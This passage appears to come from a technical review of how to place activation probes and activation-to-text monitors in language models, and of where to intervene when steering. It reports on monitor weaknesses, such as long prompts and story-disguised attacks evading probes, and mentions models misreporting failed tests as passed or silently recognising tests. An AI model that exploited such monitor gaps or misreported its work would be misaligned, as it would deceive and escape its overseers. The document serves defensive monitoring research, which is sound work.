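The usual way to build a monitor is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, compared this with two ways of using all the layers. They worked with six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of true and false statements, and read the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. The first alternative was a plain average of the probes' scores:

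average score = (1/m) · Σ Lₗ

Here Lₗ is the score from layer l, expressed as log-odds, and m is the number of layers. The second alternative gave each layer its own weight:

weights = Σ⁻¹ · d

In this formula, d lists the gap between false and true statements at each layer, and the matrix Σ records how the layers' scores vary together. A layer gets more weight if it separates the statements well and less if it mostly repeats the errors of other layers.

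| Statements | Layer chosen most often (counting from 0) | AUROC, one layer | AUROC, average | AUROC, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval2 | 28 | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TrueFalse | 21 | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HELM | 13 | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Mean of all 18 model–dataset pairs | | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The average beat the single layer in all 18 pairs, by 0.006 to 0.052. It also avoids the need to find the best layer, which may change with the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, five overlapping training sets each gave a different best layer. Averaging the whole network also beat averaging either half in all nine pairs for which Guo and colleagues made that comparison.

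Learned weights added almost nothing, and an invented example with two layers helps to explain why. Suppose one layer's probe separates true statements from false ones by 1.2 standard deviations, the other's by 1.0, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The better probe alone has an AUROC of 0.80, the average of the two has 0.815, and the best possible weights give 0.818, so most of the gain comes from including the second layer. But if the correlation were 0.8, the average would separate the statements by only 1.16 standard deviations, slightly less than the better probe alone. Because averaging can make results worse, a developer should compare it with the best single layer.

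Learning the weights also takes data. Σ has 528 separate entries to estimate for a 32-layer model and 2,080 for a 64-layer model. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the learned combination scored below the average in every pair, by up to 0.092. They also tried pulling the estimates towards a simpler pattern, which kept the score within 0.006 of the average, but they used the test results to choose how strongly to pull.

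HalluTracer, the detector that uses the plain average, had a higher AUROC than five other detectors in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Six of the 24 used TruthfulQA, where the detector had to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the model's answer would contain a factual error, as judged by GPT-5.4. HalluTracer's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 on the TrueFalse statements. Its lead over the next-best detector on TruthfulQA was also small, at 0.007 to 0.036 in the five models where it came first, while its score typically varied by 0.013 to 0.044 between test splits. The evidence for averaging is therefore stronger for statements in a prompt than for the model's own answers.

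A classifier that used only the length of a statement reached at most 0.555, so length doesn't explain the results. A classifier that used the statement's words would be a stricter check.

### Choosing tokens as well as layers

Guo and colleagues kept the token fixed, which isolates the effect of the layers. A monitor for real conversations also has to find the relevant tokens. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compares a probe on the last token at one layer with a probe that reads every token at every layer and takes the highest smoothed score. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first probe has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. The smaller probe needs fewer labels to approach its best performance, but the larger one performs better when labels are plentiful.

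For judging truth in the Qwen2.5 models, the error of the large probe (1 − AUROC) roughly follows

error = f + (0.5 − f) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D · √N), where f = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and f is the error that remains no matter how many labels are used. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. For a 72-billion-parameter model, it predicts about 0.82 with 1,000 labels. The prediction typically differs from the measured error by 0.03, which is accurate enough to show that a developer with a small model and a few hundred labels should start with the simpler probe.

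Several groups have found that probes that use more of the network do better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to catch jailbreaks, and reports that using multiple layers improved it substantially. Combining layers has also helped to detect deception. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) summarise the tokens within each layer, then combine the summaries across layers. Their versions ranged from simple pooling to an attention-based probe with up to 35 million parameters. On safety and sentiment tests, their probes beat methods that use only the model's output scores and were competitive with much larger specialised classifiers. But the probes used both more tokens and more layers than the output-score methods, so either could account for the improvement.

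Google took almost the opposite approach with Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) kept the probe at the layer halfway through the model and varied how it combined information across tokens. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but some test prompts hid the request in a very large amount of code.

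| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

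The weighted error covers nine kinds of test and counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

Averaging scores over all tokens fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. Suppose a request has 50 tokens that each score 4, surrounded by 899,950 tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.9997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens is 4, however long the rest of the prompt is. Training on long prompts solved the same problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

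Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single detector in the results, although the paper's text says one of the probes beat every language model. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

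Kramár and colleagues tested probes only at the middle layer, so their results do not show that it is the best one. They list the missing comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. Despite its better architecture, the 10-token probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### Reading inside a layer

All of these choices assume that the probe reads the residual stream, or something close to it. In a forum post, Cappelli argues that the output of the feed-forward network is a better place to read, just before the layer adds it to the stream. On this view, the stream is too crowded with information from earlier layers. Cappelli measured

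separation = 1 − cosine similarity of the average harmful and average harmless vectors

At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, the separation was 0.392 in the feed-forward output and 0.063 in the residual stream, a ratio of 6.2. In five other models, the ratio was between 2.0 and 3.9.

This measure can differ greatly between two places that a probe would read equally well. Suppose the two averages are m + δ and m − δ, where m is a component that all texts share and δ is perpendicular to it. Then

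separation = 2‖δ‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖δ‖²)

If δ has length 1 and m has length 2, the separation is 0.4. The separation falls to 0.064 if m has length 5.5, even though the distance between the averages hasn't changed. The length of m doesn't affect how well a linear probe works, because m adds the same amount to every score. A large shared component in the residual stream would therefore be enough to produce Cappelli's ratio without making harm harder to detect.

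The accompanying script also has too few prompts, with only eight harmful requests and eight harmless ones by default, and their words alone would be enough to tell the two groups apart. It records only the residual stream, so running it would not reproduce the comparison.

Guo and colleagues tested a related claim more directly by comparing AUROCs. Their detector normally reads one attention head per layer, before the head's output reaches the residual stream. When they read the residual stream instead and averaged over depth in the same way, the AUROC changed by at most 0.005 on two datasets and rose by 0.018 to 0.023 on HELM. The residual stream therefore worked about as well as the attention heads, or better. Feed-forward outputs could still be better for some properties, which a developer could test by training the same probe on those outputs and on the residual stream.

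### Monitors that turn activations into text

A probe can detect only a property chosen in advance. Other tools describe activations in words, which may reveal a problem that nobody thought to train a probe for. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic now treats activation monitoring as more urgent because its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

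*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a residual-stream vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it.

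The Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used to find "Texas" in the middle layers, lists words instead of writing a description. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping the activations at each layer, fitting a separate version of the lens to each group, and giving little weight to groups that produced poor results. The improved lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. It still uses one linear map per layer, so a monitor can apply it at any layer with a fitted map.

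Both tools still require choosing a layer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary by layer. A claim that appears at one layer is therefore a lead to investigate. It becomes much better evidence if it recurs across neighbouring layers and a separate probe or an intervention supports it.

### Where to intervene

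To steer a model, a developer might expect to do best by acting while a concept is still forming. Henry predicted this before running the full analysis: removing a concept should work best in the middle of its zone, the stretch of layers around a peak in separation. The removal subtracts the part of each vector that lies along the concept's direction u, which has length one:

h ← h − (h · u) · u

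An intervention should suppress the concept strongly while leaving unrelated predictions alone. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, intervening after the zone did this better than intervening in the middle of it. The concept's direction persisted through the later layers, so removing it worked about equally well at many depths, but removal damaged other abilities least in the late layers. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models.

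Henry suggests that only the first group stores concepts redundantly. But the models in that group are also older designs, so the difference could have another cause. The Gemma results are especially uncertain. Removing the estimated direction left a probe's AUROC at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. Henry's estimated direction for Gemma apparently captured too little of the concept for removing it to be a strong test.

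In the companion paper, Henry tested whether removing a concept's direction works better once the direction has stopped rotating. For each zone, Henry removed the direction either at the peak or at the "handoff layer", the first layer after the zone, and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. (The last zone runs to the end of the network, so its handoff layer is the final layer.) Across 17 concepts in 29 models, removal at the handoff layer worked better in 69% of trials.

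That result has a simpler explanation. The handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, and removing a concept later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild it before the measurement. Henry tested this with controls at other layers.

| Handoff layers compared with | Handoff layers better |
|---|---|
| the peak of each zone | 341 of 493 trials (69.2%) |
| one layer, matched in depth to the first handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
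| one layer per zone, each matched in depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| random layers, in 13 models | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

The comparison behind the 94.5% was unfair, so it isn't strong support for waiting. It removed the direction at an average of 2.6 handoff layers but at only one control layer, which was usually much earlier. Once Henry matched the number and depth of the layers, the advantage was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.46). Even this control isn't perfect, because in 453 of the 493 trials at least one matched layer had to come from inside a zone. The random layers could fall at any depth, so the 76.5% may again reflect how late the handoff layers are.

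The choice of direction matters. Removing the concept's direction at the handoff layers reduced separation by an average of 66%, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The exact layer matters much less than the approximate depth, at least for this measure.

Unlike with monitors, using more layers doesn't always help with steering. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, removing a concept at all of its handoff layers suppressed it less, on average, than removing it at the single best layer. One possible reason is that the first removal changes the activations, so the directions measured beforehand no longer fit the later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, using all the handoff layers worked better for 13 of 16 concepts.

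Henry measured separation inside the model, not its output. Removing a concept at a late layer might erase it from the final layer after the model has already used it to choose its answer. Earlier layers can work better when the measure is behaviour. For example, adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B produced far more refusals at layer 8 than at layer 14. The experiments that steered correctness and judgment don't show which layer works best, because each used only one layer per model. For now, the only reliable way to find a steering layer is to try several and measure the model's behaviour.

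### A procedure for choosing layers

Suppose a developer wants to detect when a coding agent reports failed tests as passed, and perhaps to steer it away from doing so.

1. Fix the target behaviour and its labels. The test logs show which reports are false, so the labels needn't depend on another model's opinion. The developer also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If one report in 1,000 is false, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag about 10,900 reports in a million, and only 900 of those will be false. A high AUROC can hide this problem. A second, more expensive check on the flagged reports, like the one Kramár and colleagues used, would make such a monitor practical.

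2. Sweep the layers on held-out data. The developer trains a probe at every layer on one set of projects, uses a second set to choose between the best layer, the average and learned weights, and measures the final score on a third. Keeping each project within one set prevents near-copies of the same report from inflating the score. The sweep should also compare the last token with the highest-scoring stretch of tokens. If several layers are within the measurement error of each other, the plain average is a sensible default as long as it does at least as well.

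3. Compare the probe with a text-only baseline. If the baseline does equally well, the activations add nothing and the simpler classifier is enough. Closely matched examples make this a harder test. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, for instance, pairs a request about printing passable "twenty pound notes" with one about "stage money", keeping the other words the same.

4. Test on the model's own outputs. False reports that a person or another model wrote may be easier to detect than the agent's own, as prepared answers were for the correctness detector in Qwen2-7B. The test should also include longer sessions than the training data, since length was what defeated the simplest Gemini probes.

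5. Verify by intervention. The developer adds or removes the direction at several depths and counts false reports, with random directions of equal size as a control and unrelated coding tasks to measure side effects. If nothing changes, the probe can still be a useful monitor, but its direction is a poor choice for steering. If both will run together, the monitor needs another test with steering switched on, because the added vector can shift the scores at every later layer.

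6. Repeat the process for each new model. The best relative depth in a related model is a reasonable place to start looking, but the probe's weights won't carry over in general. Results from smaller models can help with planning. Laws fitted to the smaller members of a model family predicted the probe error of larger ones to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, so the developer can estimate how many labels to collect before training the new probe. Fine-tuning calls for another check too, since it can weaken a harm signal at the end of the prompt while leaving it intact a few tokens earlier.
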